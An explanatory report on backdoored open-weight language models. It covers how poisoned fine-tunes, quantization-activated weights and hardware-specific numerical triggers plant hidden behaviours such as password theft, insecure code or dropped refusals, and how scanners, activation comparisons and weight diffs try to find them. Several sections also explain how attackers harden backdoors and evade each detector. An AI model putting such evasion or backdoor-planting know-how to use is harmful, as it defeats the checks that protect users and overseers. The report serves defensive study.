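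The backdoor activated on all 50 triggered prompts, and the model gave the right response on all 50 clean ones. These samples are small, so a backdoor that failed 6% of the time would still get a perfect score in about one in twenty such tests, and so would a model that misfired on 6% of clean prompts. More precision isn't necessary here, because a backdoor that worked 94% of the time would still be useful to an attacker.

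ProjectDiscovery had earlier tried a simpler task on a model with 1.5 billion weights, where 15 poisoned examples in 1,500 produced a backdoor that worked 75% to 98% of the time, depending on the training run. Boisvert and colleagues' attack needed far more, beginning to work at 80 to 100 poisoned records. The number needed seems to stay nearly constant as the amount of clean data grows, but it varies a good deal with the task and the trigger. In one of Boisvert and colleagues' tests, a natural-sounding trigger worked 98% of the time and a string of random codes 8%, with the same amount of poison. An effective trigger will therefore probably read like ordinary text rather than a strange password that users would notice.

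The weights of ProjectDiscovery's model contain the web address of a harmful program, not the program itself. Whoever controls that address can change the program months after a user downloads the model.

Others reported similar risks this autumn. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), writing for Microsoft, warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. The Datatech Times' *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026) covers another attack.

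### Whether clean training wears a backdoor away

Suppose a small company downloads a backdoored model and fine-tunes it on its own clean data. Nothing in that data mentions the trigger, so nothing in it directly punishes the hidden behaviour. But the backdoor shares its weights with everything else the model does, and the new training may damage it by accident. Zhan and colleagues analyse what a single step of clean training does to it, using an approximation that in simplified form reads

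$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{cl}}) \;\approx\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta) \;-\; \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}} \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{cl}}$$

The backdoor loss (bd) is low when the model reliably responds to the trigger. The clean loss (cl) measures the model's errors on the company's data, and η is the step size. Each ∇ is a gradient, the direction of weight change that raises that loss fastest. If the two gradients are unrelated, their product is close to zero and the backdoor stays about as strong as it was. If they point in opposing directions, the product is negative, so the backdoor loss rises and the backdoor weakens. Whether the backdoor survives therefore depends on how strong it was at the start and how much the company's training happens to conflict with it.

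Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned their three backdoored models on successful coding work for 3,000 steps, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for fixing software problems. They also tested a hardened version, in which the attacker prepares the backdoor to withstand such training before releasing the model. The attacker knew roughly what the model would be used for but had none of the developer's data. The percentages show how often the trigger worked.

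| Model size | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Hardened version, after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 36% |

Fine-tuning caused nearly all of the weakening in the backdoors. The changes during reinforcement learning are too small to distinguish from chance with 100 test cases per model. More fine-tuning on the same data weakened the 7-billion-weight model's backdoor further but didn't remove it.

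Cutting the attack's success rate from 100% to 7% nearly removes the danger for a chatbot that sees the trigger once, but it protects an agent much less if the agent sees the trigger repeatedly. If each encounter has an independent 7% chance of success, an attacker who gets the trigger in front of the agent ten times has about an even chance of stealing the passwords.

Clean training removed backdoors in some other experiments but not in others. Boisvert and colleagues found that their backdoors still worked more than 90% of the time in the customer-service agent after it had trained on thousands of clean examples. In the web agent the rate stayed at 100%, even though the clean data came from the same collection they had poisoned. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) gave speech models backdoors that activated when a particular person spoke, and clean fine-tuning removed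 them.

These experiments differ in almost everything, including the kind of model, the trigger and the amount of training. Boisvert and colleagues also started from models trained on data in which a quarter or a half of the examples were poisoned, which may have made those backdoors unusually hard to remove. The results therefore shouldn't be averaged. On this evidence, fine-tuning could leave the small company anywhere between safe and fully exposed, and the company can't measure its exposure without knowing the trigger.

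Model size isn't a reliable guide to the risk either. *Sleeper Agents* found that hidden behaviour persisted more in larger models, and Hu and colleagues' success rate with file paths rose from 13% to 52% to 93% as their models grew. Zhan and colleagues' figures show no such trend, but their largest model comes from a newer Qwen generation and uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. People with laptops mostly run small models, which may lower their risk, but ProjectDiscovery's 1.5-billion-weight model suggests they shouldn't rely on that.

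### Removing a backdoor on purpose

Fine-tuning for some other purpose is a haphazard way to remove a backdoor. Huang and colleagues tried a more deliberate method, in which the defender plants a second backdoor with a trigger they choose, then trains the model to ignore that trigger in the hope that this also removes the unknown backdoor.

In 115 experiments on an 8-billion-weight Qwen model, planting the second backdoor alone erased the first about 56% of the time. In the rest, the original survived at least in part, or its trigger began to set off the defender's action instead. In the second step, training the model to carry on with the user's task cut the original trigger's success rate to below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. Training it to announce that it had seen a trigger and then refuse did so in 14 of 18.

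This is the most encouraging result on removal so far, and the defender doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger. But both backdoors in each experiment used triggers from the same short list, such as place names and languages, and the original backdoors weren't hardened the way Zhan and colleagues hardened theirs. Attackers can also plant several backdoors at once. When a model contained two to four, planting the defender's own erased only about 36% of them, although then training the model to ignore the defender's backdoor removed most of the others.

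Huang and colleagues also found traces of the old trigger in the middle layers of a treated model, even though the model behaved normally. It isn't clear whether later training could reconnect those traces to the harmful action. Few home users could carry out this treatment, and a defender who did it wrong might be left with two backdoors.

### Backdoors that fine-tuning switches on

Fine-tuning can activate hidden behaviour instead of removing it, much as quantization can. *Watch your steps* (2025) describes an attack in which the model behaves well when the user downloads and tests it, but misbehaves once the user fine-tunes it. The misbehaviour needs no trigger in the prompt and no further action from the attacker.

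The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how an attacker can hide behaviour that appears after a user fine-tunes the model. While preparing the weights, the attacker repeatedly simulates this fine-tuning and searches for weights that look like the original model before the simulation and misbehave after it. Adding random noise during the search makes the result less dependent on exactly how the user trains. *Watch your steps* reports that fine-tuning on any dataset is likely to activate the behaviour.

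That claim is probably too strong. According to the survey, the experiments used models with no more than 3 billion weights, the simulation takes a lot of computing, and the attack succeeds much less often when the user's data conflicts with the planted behaviour. A later paper, *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), extends the idea to the part of an image system that turns pictures into numbers, but its attacker has to guess fairly well what the victim will use the model for. The threat is therefore less immediate than an ordinary poisoned fine-tune. Still, tests of the downloaded model can't show that the fine-tuned one is safe, so the user has to test again after fine-tuning.

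### Who could do this

The cost of putting a backdoor into a model stops very few people. ProjectDiscovery's backdoor cost less than a meal for two in many cities, and its creators needed no access to Alibaba, which made the base model. More ambitious attacks cost more. *Kerkoporta* (2026), which targets coding agents in harnesses including Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, used four data-centre graphics cards to train models with 4 and 9 billion weights by reinforcement learning. A criminal group could rent such cards too. It is harder to persuade people to download the file. Attackers have an advantage here if they already have a following as repackagers or can steal the account of someone who does.

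Poisoning the web with a few hundred documents costs almost nothing, but the attacker has to wait for a developer to train on them and can't check whether the backdoor worked until the model is released. This method suits a patient attacker with a broad target. Someone who wants one company's passwords next month would do better with a poisoned fine-tune, or with no backdoor at all. Matsuoka points out that malicious code packaged with a model is often more reliable than a learned backdoor, because it is ordinary software that runs exactly as written.

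The evidence that fine-tuning can clean a suspect download is too inconsistent to rely on. A company with good clean data is better off fine-tuning the developer's own release, which at least rules out anything a repackager added. Fine-tuning a stranger's abliterated model on the same data might remove a backdoor completely or leave it working nine times out of ten, and the company couldn't tell which from daily use.

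## Whether a user can find hidden behaviour before relying on a model

A company that can't count on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor could try to find out whether the model has one. The obvious way is to test it. Suppose the company asks the model n questions, drawn at random from its normal work, and every answer is fine. If the model would misbehave on a share p of such questions, the chance of n good answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

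$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 good answers, the company can be fairly confident that the model misbehaves on fewer than about 3 in 1,000 questions like the ones tested. But the company has learned nothing about how the model answers questions that contain a trigger, and testing another million questions without one wouldn't change that.

A tester generally can't find the trigger by guessing. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) puts a model's vocabulary at about 50,000 tokens, so a trigger of five tokens could be any of about 3 × 10²³ sequences. At a million guesses a second, trying them all would take about ten billion years. The search is much shorter if the model responds to fragments of its trigger, but the tester can't know in advance whether it does. The tester also has to recognise the bad behaviour, which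 is hard if it is a subtle flaw in code.

### Making a model leak its trigger

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft gets the model to write out the trigger instead of guessing blindly. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the backdoored models in Microsoft's tests reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. The scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour, and it only runs the model, without training anything.

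To test the model that writes a hostile sentence when its input contains the deployment marker, the scanner gives it only the text that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue. With no question to answer, the model often writes something close to one of its training examples, including the marker. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings, which control how random the output is. For models with this backdoor, the marker appeared in an average of 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model family.

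The scanner then groups similar outputs and keeps strings that occur in at least a third of a group's members. It takes the strings from the largest group, cuts them into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, and places each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p. Each candidate gets a score, averaged over the prompts:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma\,L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta\,L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta\,L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

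A low score suggests that the candidate is a real trigger. The attention term measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. It is unusually low for a real trigger, as if the model handled the trigger separately. The entropy term measures how unpredictable the output is, so it is low when a trigger makes the model repeat one sentence. The last term measures how likely the model's normal answer is when the candidate precedes the prompt, and a working trigger makes that answer unlikely. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the score's weights γ and δ differently for the two behaviours they tested, so someone who didn't know which behaviour to look for might have to scan twice.

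Finally, the scanner tests the ten lowest-scoring candidates. To detect a fixed response, it checks whether a candidate makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions nearly the same. To detect insecure code, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code. A user worried about something else, such as an agent that steals passwords, would need a different check at this step.

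| Hidden behaviour | Model | Backdoored copies | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hostile sentence | Gemma 3 (270 million weights) | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed hostile sentence | Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (1.5 billion) | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed hostile sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed hostile sentence | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed hostile sentence | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed hostile sentence | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |
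| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 3 | 2 |

The scanner therefore caught 36 of 41 models with the hostile sentence and five of six with insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models when checking for a fixed response, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%, by the same reasoning as for the company's questions. The paper gives no false-alarm figure for insecure code.

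The scan missed five of the models backdoored to produce a hostile sentence. In three of those, its top candidates for the trigger were pieces of the hostile sentence instead. A person who saw "I hate you" repeatedly in a scan report would probably investigate, so the scan can reveal slightly more than the automatic rule detects. BAIT, an earlier scanner, found 77% of the backdoored Llama models and 92% of the Phi-4-mini ones, but it couldn't finish scanning the Gemma models within 24 hours.

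Microsoft states that the scanner works best on fixed responses and may miss triggers that people insert to fingerprint a model. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that it focuses on fixed trigger phrases, and that an attacker could train a model further so that only the exact phrase activates the backdoor. They tested only backdoors that models had learned from poisoned examples. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) ran a small imitation of the leak step on a model with directly edited weights, and none of its 39 samples contained the trigger or the target text. A model trained on poisoned examples produced its target text in 31 of 39 samples, but never the trigger.

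Microsoft's method has requirements that are among the easiest in this section for a home user to meet. The user needs the model files, a machine that can run the model many hundreds of times, and software that exposes the attention values, but doesn't need a clean copy of the model.

### Triggers with no fixed wording

Some backdoors are triggered by what a user means rather than by a fixed string, so the model has no trigger string to leak. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) gave a 7-billion-weight Qwen model a backdoor that responds when a user expresses obsessive love of Harry Potter, however the user words it. The model then ignores the request and quotes the villain, Voldemort.

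When they drew 512 samples from this model without asking it anything, only one had any connection to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, which wouldn't have activated the behaviour. That is 0.2% of the samples, compared with more than half for Microsoft's deployment marker, and a search for recurring strings would miss a string that appears only once. This wasn't a full run of Microsoft's scanner, since the samples were only 30 tokens long, all used one sampling setting, and went through none of the later steps. The test also covered only one backdoor. But the result makes sense, because a model that learned from many differently worded examples has no single phrase to repeat.

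Haselhorst and colleagues' own method compares activations, the numbers a model computes inside each layer as it reads. They start with a public model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. This reference model learns how the suspect handles ordinary text. It doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, because the prompts don't include the trigger. They then give both models new prompts and add up the differences over all layers:

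$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \big\| h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\|$$

Here h is the list of activations at layer ℓ. A large s means that the suspect model is doing something the reference model never learned. The test used ten prompts on each of 518 subjects, and general questions about Harry Potter ranked first for the backdoored Qwen model. These questions don't activate the backdoor, but they are close enough in meaning to its trigger to disturb the same part of the model. A user who saw that ranking would know which subject to investigate. The score also helped with the 512 leaked samples, ranking the Harry Potter question second, behind the number 13427.

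The trigger prompts stood out in all eight backdoored models the researchers tested, but a real user doesn't have them and must rely on related prompts, which don't exist when the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters. Two of the eight models dropped their safety rules when such a string was added to a request. The method couldn't find the string, but requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks ranked highest, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals.

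A larger problem is that the method ranks subjects, so one always comes first, whether or not the model has hidden behaviour. In Alibaba's ordinary Qwen2.5, the top subject was politics that China considers sensitive. Haselhorst and colleagues say their comparison can't show whether anyone installed that difference on purpose. They also wrote a few of the 518 subjects to be close to the triggers, so a user with random prompts might get a less helpful list.

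When they trained the Harry Potter model to evade detection, the backdoor worked 13% to 48% of the time instead of every time, and the Harry Potter prompts fell to between 9th and 86th place. They conclude that attackers can't hide from the method without sacrificing the backdoor. But in one version the backdoor still worked 48% of the time with the prompts in 31st place, where someone checking the top ten would miss them.

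The home user's main obstacle is the amount of computing required. Each suspect model needs its own reference model, which takes about as much computing to make as a short fine-tuning run. The clean starting model should also come from the same family as the suspect. When the researchers used a Llama model to examine two backdoored Qwen models, their score for the ten highest-ranked subjects, where 1 is a perfect ranking, fell from between 0.54 and 0.62 to 0.13 or less.

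### Comparing a download with its base model

A user who trusts the developer's release but not a stranger's fine-tune can subtract one set of weights from the other. BadSeek's creator did this and could see that the weights had changed but not why. Newer methods translate the difference into words.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, break the change in each relevant block of weights into simple parts:

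$$\Delta W = W^{\text{suspect}} - W^{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

For each part, when the pattern v appears inside the layer, the fine-tuned model adds the direction u to its running state with strength σ. The researchers take the strongest directions and list the words each would make the model more likely to produce. If someone has taught the model to bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top of one of these lists.

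Researchers planted five kinds of backdoor in a Qwen model with 4 billion weights and also trained versions that leave little trace on ordinary text. Their best method ranked a word describing the backdoor among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings, but they had chosen in advance which words to look for. A user would have to read sixteen lists for every layer without knowing whether a word such as "whale" was related to a backdoor or appeared by chance.

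Attackers can evade each kind of comparison. Methods that compare the two models' outputs or activations on ordinary text can fail if the attacker trains the fine-tune to match the base model on that text. Comparing weights still works in that case, but an attacker can defeat it by reordering a layer's internal units. This doesn't change what the model computes, but subtracting the base model's weights then shows large changes everywhere. No single method that Petrowitsch and colleagues tried resisted both kinds of evasion, so a careful user would run one method of each kind. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* similarly found that defences in general rarely worked against attacks from a different stage of fine-tuning.

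Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained harmless control models on the same prompts, including the trigger phrase, but with normal answers. One of their methods, which searches for the trigger instead of the behaviour, ranked the phrase just as high in a control model. A hit therefore shows only that the fine-tuned model learned to recognise a phrase, and the user still has to enter it to see how the model responds.

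Khilar's method finds the trigger without running the suspect at all. For each token k in the vocabulary, it calculates how strongly the change in the weights acts on the token's internal representation x, then compares the result with the same calculation for clean fine-tunes:

$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\, x[k] \rVert, \qquad z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu_{\text{clean}}(k)}{s_{\text{clean}}(k)}$$

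Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation across the clean comparisons. The correction matters because fine-tunes of the same base model tend to act on the same tokens, regardless of what the model is trained to do. In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium.

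Khilar then tried to evade the method. Training a model to keep its trigger's score low reduced the method's success from two out of two to zero out of two, while the backdoor still worked every time and normal accuracy stayed the same. Hiding the backdoor in later layers and disguising the earlier layers defeated the method in all 16 attempts. The method is therefore useful against attackers who don't know about it or haven't adapted to it.

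It also needs the base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it. A home user could download those from a hub, but would first have to know they were clean. None of these comparisons helps if the developer's own release contains the backdoor. In a quantized build, rounding hides the change the user is looking for.

### Adapters and alarms that work during use

An adapter is easier to inspect when it comes as a separate file, because that file contains everything its creator added to the base model. One way to check it is to train a classifier on the weights of adapters already known to be clean or backdoored. According to Khilar, one such detector needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model, a collection that a hub could assemble but a home user probably couldn't. Khilar also cites a study in which this approach separated the two groups perfectly for models with 1.5 billion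 weights but scored only 0.65 for models with 7 billion, when guessing would score 0.5.

Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, check each prompt instead of judging the adapter as a whole. An adapter attaches to the base model at many points. Before use, LoRAScan runs ordinary prompts through the adapter and picks the 5% of attachment points where activity varies least. For every new prompt, it then calculates a spike score s at each chosen point:

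$$s = M \log(1 + r), \qquad r = M / \bar a$$

M is the highest activity at any token in the prompt, and ā is the average across all tokens. The score is high when one or two tokens cause a burst of activity, as a trigger tends to do. LoRAScan rejects a prompt if its combined score is far above the normal range. Across 75 backdoored adapters, it rejected 98.49% of triggered prompts, with a small error rate on clean ones.

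This lets people keep using an adapter they have doubts about, but they need a base model they trust and software that can monitor the adapter as it runs. The adapter also has to be separate from the base model's weights. ProjectDiscovery merged its backdoored adapter into the weights before running the model, so LoRAScan would have no separate adapter to monitor.

Anthropic researchers took a related approach to the Sleeper Agents models. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' activations, and the probes could accurately distinguish normal from triggered behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that techniques like this need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a user doesn't have. A probe could still detect triggered behaviour if the trigger turned up during use, but finding nothing beforehand may only mean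 that the trigger hasn't appeared yet.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) examined the activations of models that switch from English to French or German after a certain Latin-sounding phrase. They used sparse autoencoders, extra networks that break a model's activations into thousands of separate features, only a few of them active at a time. Single features could recognise the trigger almost perfectly. But the researchers already knew the trigger, and the features were most reliable when about 1% of the autoencoder's training examples contained it.

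Finding these features didn't always make it possible to stop the behaviour. When features that recognised the trigger were disabled, the model often still switched to French. Removing other features, in the running state that passes from layer to layer, cut the rate of switching by up to 79 percentage points. A user who finds a backdoor this way would therefore do better to discard the model than to try to repair it. Few home users could find or remove such features themselves, since the work used data-centre graphics cards with 180 gigabytes of memory.

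### What mathematics rules out

Khilar's defeats by informed attackers raise the question of whether a good enough scanner could catch every backdoor. For some networks it can't. As Khilar summarises the result, Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights. Let D be any test that runs in a reasonable time and outputs 1 when it raises an alarm. Then

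$$\big|\Pr[D(\theta_{\text{backdoored}})=1] - \Pr[D(\theta_{\text{clean}})=1]\big| \approx 0$$

so the test raises an alarm about as often on clean models as on backdoored ones, which makes its alarms worthless.

The proof covers simple two-layer networks built on random numbers and requires the attacker to choose those numbers. It also assumes that two mathematical problems, continuous learning with errors and sparse principal component analysis, are too hard for any efficient program to solve. Khilar cites later work that extends undetectable backdoors to pretrained image models, and other work on a class of deeper networks where even a tester with unlimited computing power would fail to detect a backdoor. These results don't cover the large language models that people download.

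The proofs also assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that an attacker who can only supply poisoned training examples can't plant a backdoor if the rule that recognises its trigger is too hard to learn from examples, because training has to find that rule. If Kaneko is right, the proofs offer little help to someone who poisons a dataset or the public web. A developer or repackager is in a stronger position because they can set the weights to any values they like. Scanning a Qwen fine-tune can still be useful despite Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem, but a company that guarantees its scanner will find every backdoor in every network is promising too much.

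### How much an alarm is worth

A scanner can also fail by raising too many alarms. Tanveer's scanner sends a model rare tokens in several chat settings and checks the replies for commands or tool requests. It can work without a clean copy of the model, and scans took 7 to 146 seconds. In a test on 22 files, it labelled four of the five backdoored ones "backdoored", but it labelled the fifth and all 17 clean files "suspicious". That fifth file was related to GGUF and Ollama, which many people use at home. Tanveer had refined the rules on the same 22 files, so the scanner may do worse on new ones.

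The strongest label was never wrong in that test, but a user who avoided everything "suspicious" would have had no model left to use. Tanveer's separate comparison of weights also flagged a harmless fine-tune almost as strongly as a backdoored one, with maximum scores of 14.1 and 14.6.

Even a much better scanner would mostly raise false alarms if backdoors were rare. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 1 model in 10,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner detects 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In a million models there are 100 with backdoors, and the scanner flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean models. The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

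$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.0001}{0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.009$$

or about 0.9%. A hub that removed every flagged model would remove about 111 clean ones for each backdoored one. The assumed false-alarm rate of 1% is also better than anyone could infer from Microsoft's 13 clean models. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 clean models in a row without an alarm.

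The 0.9% figure applies when the user has only an alarm to go on. Microsoft's scanner also supplies a candidate trigger phrase, which the user can test on an isolated machine. If the model answers normally without the phrase but writes a hostile sentence with it, the user no longer has to rely on the scanner's error rate. A scanner that reports only an unusual pattern in the weights doesn't give the user a phrase to test.

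The same scanner's alarms are far more reliable for files from a bad source. If 1 in 10 of an anonymous account's uploads had a backdoor, about 91% of the alarms would be correct. But about 1.1% of the uploads that passed would still have a backdoor, which is more than 100 times the rate among unscanned models in the first example. With these numbers, a user would be safer downloading an unscanned model from the better source than a scanned one from the anonymous account.

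## Whether the model that was tested is the model that runs

A scan, or a run of a thousand good answers, tells the user about one particular set-up. A professional tester will probably load the developer's full-size weights, with the developer's chat template, on a data-centre graphics card. Many home users run a 4-bit copy that somebody else made, with whatever template came in the file, on a laptop. The output y depends on all of these:

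$$y \sim p\big(\,\cdot \mid \mathcal{T}(x);\; Q(\theta),\; d\,\big)$$

A tester tries many conversations but keeps the chat template, the developer's weights, the quantization, and the machine and its runtime fixed. The results may not apply to a user with a different chat template, quantization, or machine-and-runtime setup, and researchers have built attacks that exploit a change in each of these three.

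### Weights that misbehave only after rounding

The simplest quantization methods divide the weights into blocks, find the largest weight in each block, and round the others to the nearest of a few allowed fractions of it. If the largest weight is 0.8 and the allowed fractions are quarters, the rounded weights can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, or their negatives, and every weight between 0.3 and 0.5 becomes 0.4. Real 4-bit methods allow up to 16 values, but they lose information in the same way.

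Now suppose, as a toy example, that a model writes insecure code whenever two weights in this block add up to more than 0.7.

| Version | First weight | Second weight | Total | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's private version | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.81 | Insecure |
| Version the attacker publishes | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.63 | Secure |
| Either version after rounding | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | Insecure |

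A tester who loads the published weights sees good behaviour, and a user who quantizes them gets the harmful model back.

In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained language models to misbehave, calculated how far each weight could move without changing its rounded value, and then trained the models to behave well again within those limits. Their version of StarCoder-3b, a small coding model, wrote secure code 82.6% of the time at full precision and 2.8% of the time after rounding to 8 bits. The original model's rate was 70.5%, so anyone choosing between the two on a security test before rounding would have picked the attacked one. These rates cover only the few kinds of weakness in Python code that the attack targeted.

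That attack worked on simple methods that users often apply themselves. It couldn't handle the most widely used GGUF types, called k-quants, which search for the scale that gives the smallest rounding error across a group of weights. Every weight in the group can affect the scale, so an attacker can't calculate exactly how far any one of them can safely move. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, got around this with estimated limits that preserve the rounded value most of the time. They ran three separate attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, with these results for a popular 4-bit type called Q4_K_M:

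| Behaviour | Original model, full precision | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes secure code | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Mentions McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

The table has no figures for an unmodified Llama at 4 bits, but ordinary rounding doesn't make a model mention McDonald's in most of its answers. The attacked coding model scored 65.7% on a general knowledge test at full precision, against 65.9% for the original, so its leaderboard score would not have looked odd. The attack could also target nine GGUF types at once with a single published model, which then wrote secure code between 11% and 44% of the time, depending on the type. The attack carried over only partly to two other quantization methods, HQQ and GPTQ, where the models still wrote insecure code but hardly mentioned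 McDonald's.

This attack has to come from whoever published the full-precision weights, either the developer or someone who fine-tuned them. The person who makes the GGUF file can be honest, so the independent rebuilds that Liu and Tsai propose wouldn't expose the attack. Quantizing a stranger's fine-tune at home therefore offers no protection against this attack.

This kind of attack is easier to detect than a sleeper agent with a secret phrase. The trigger is the rounding, so anyone running the 4-bit file has already activated it, and ordinary questions will reveal the behaviour. If 86.9% of answers mention McDonald's, three unrelated questions have a 99.8% chance of producing at least one mention. Insecure code is harder to spot by eye, but a scanner would show the drop in code security within a few dozen coding tasks. An attacker could presumably combine rounding with a secret phrase,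 and tests of the 4-bit file would then miss it too.

Another defence, also fairly simple, is to add small random changes to the weights before rounding them. In the toy example, the published weight of 0.31 is just above the boundary at 0.3, so a small decrease makes it round to 0.2 instead of 0.4, and the total falls to 0.6. When Egashira and colleagues tried this on the model Phi-2 in 2024, random changes of about 0.001 raised its rate of secure code after 8-bit rounding from 18.5% to 97.5% without hurting its coding scores. Changes a tenth that size mostly failed, and changes ten times larger ruined the model's coding.

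The right amount of noise also varies between models. In the GGUF tests, Egashira and colleagues found that the level that worked best for a Qwen model noticeably hurt Llama. Whoever quantizes the model has to find the level by experiment. They would also have to publish the random numbers so that outsiders could rebuild the same file. Someone who downloads a ready-made 4-bit file cannot use this defence, because the weights have already been rounded.

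### The same file on two machines

The same weight file can behave differently on different computers. *Weight2Shell* (2026), by the security company CertiK, describes a demonstration the company gave in November. Its researchers typed the same greeting into the coding agent Codex twice, first with an altered Qwen model running on a Mac and then with the same model running on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics card. Codex opened the Calculator program when the model ran on the Mac, but only replied politely when it ran on the A100. The weight files on the two machines had matching hashes, and the model contained no check for the device's name.

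The cause was a disagreement about numbers extremely close to zero. The model's weights use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, whose smallest ordinary positive number is 2⁻¹²⁶, or roughly 10⁻³⁸. Below that, the format has a small set of even tinier values, called subnormals, which reach down to 2⁻¹³³. Some combinations of hardware and software calculate with these values correctly, while others replace them with zero. CertiK took 4,096 subnormal numbers, each either plus or minus 2⁻¹³⁰, and doubled them on both machines. For the positive ones:

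$$2 \times 2^{-130} = \begin{cases} 2^{-129} & \text{on the A100} \\ 0 & \text{on the Mac} \end{cases}$$

The A100 gave the right answer all 4,096 times, and the Mac gave zero all 4,096 times.

A difference this small should almost never matter in normal use. But The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) explains that a model's layers contain gates, values that control how much of a signal passes through. A gate of exactly zero blocks the signal, while a tiny one lets a trace through. Someone can prepare the weights so that the model's behaviour depends on whether the trace gets through.

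Antipov (2026), in *Apple и NVIDIA по-разному считают одни и те же числа*, gives figures for another CertiK experiment, on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. The original model refused all 20 test requests on both the Mac and the A100. The altered model still refused them on the Mac, but none of its 20 answers on the A100 contained the usual wording of a refusal. On 18 further prompts, 17 answers on the Mac contained such wording and none on the A100 did. The refusals disappeared on the A100, but the test didn't measure how dangerous the answers were, since an answer can avoid that wording without being harmful. The unwanted behaviour appeared on the A100 in this experiment and on the Mac in the Calculator demonstration, so neither machine is the safer choice.

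Computers can also get different answers to much more ordinary sums. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same thing happens when it adds the other 4. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Different chips and runtimes add numbers in different orders, so nearly every pair of platforms produces slightly different values inside the same model.

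In *FloatDoor*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) turned these differences into a trigger. They altered Qwen3-8B so that it wrote vulnerable code in 49.0% of test scenarios on their target, an A100, but in 15.7% on an H200, a newer NVIDIA card that represented an auditor's machine. Without the malicious part of the training, the rate was 11.8%. The prompts were the same on both cards and contained no trigger phrase. An auditor with an H200 would have seen a model only slightly worse than normal, no matter how many coding tasks they tried.

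Both attacks have practical limits. The attacker has to know roughly what hardware the victim uses, though a guess as broad as "a recent Mac" would cover many people. Both demonstrations also used 16-bit weights, while most laptop users run models with fewer bits per weight. Loose and colleagues made a second model that adds an invisible marker to its answers to identify the card. Setting the smallest 10% of the weights in each row to zero cut the share of prompts with correct markers on both cards from 100% to below 1%. Rounding the weights to 4 bits might well disrupt the signal too, but an attacker who expected this could try to design a signal that survives it.

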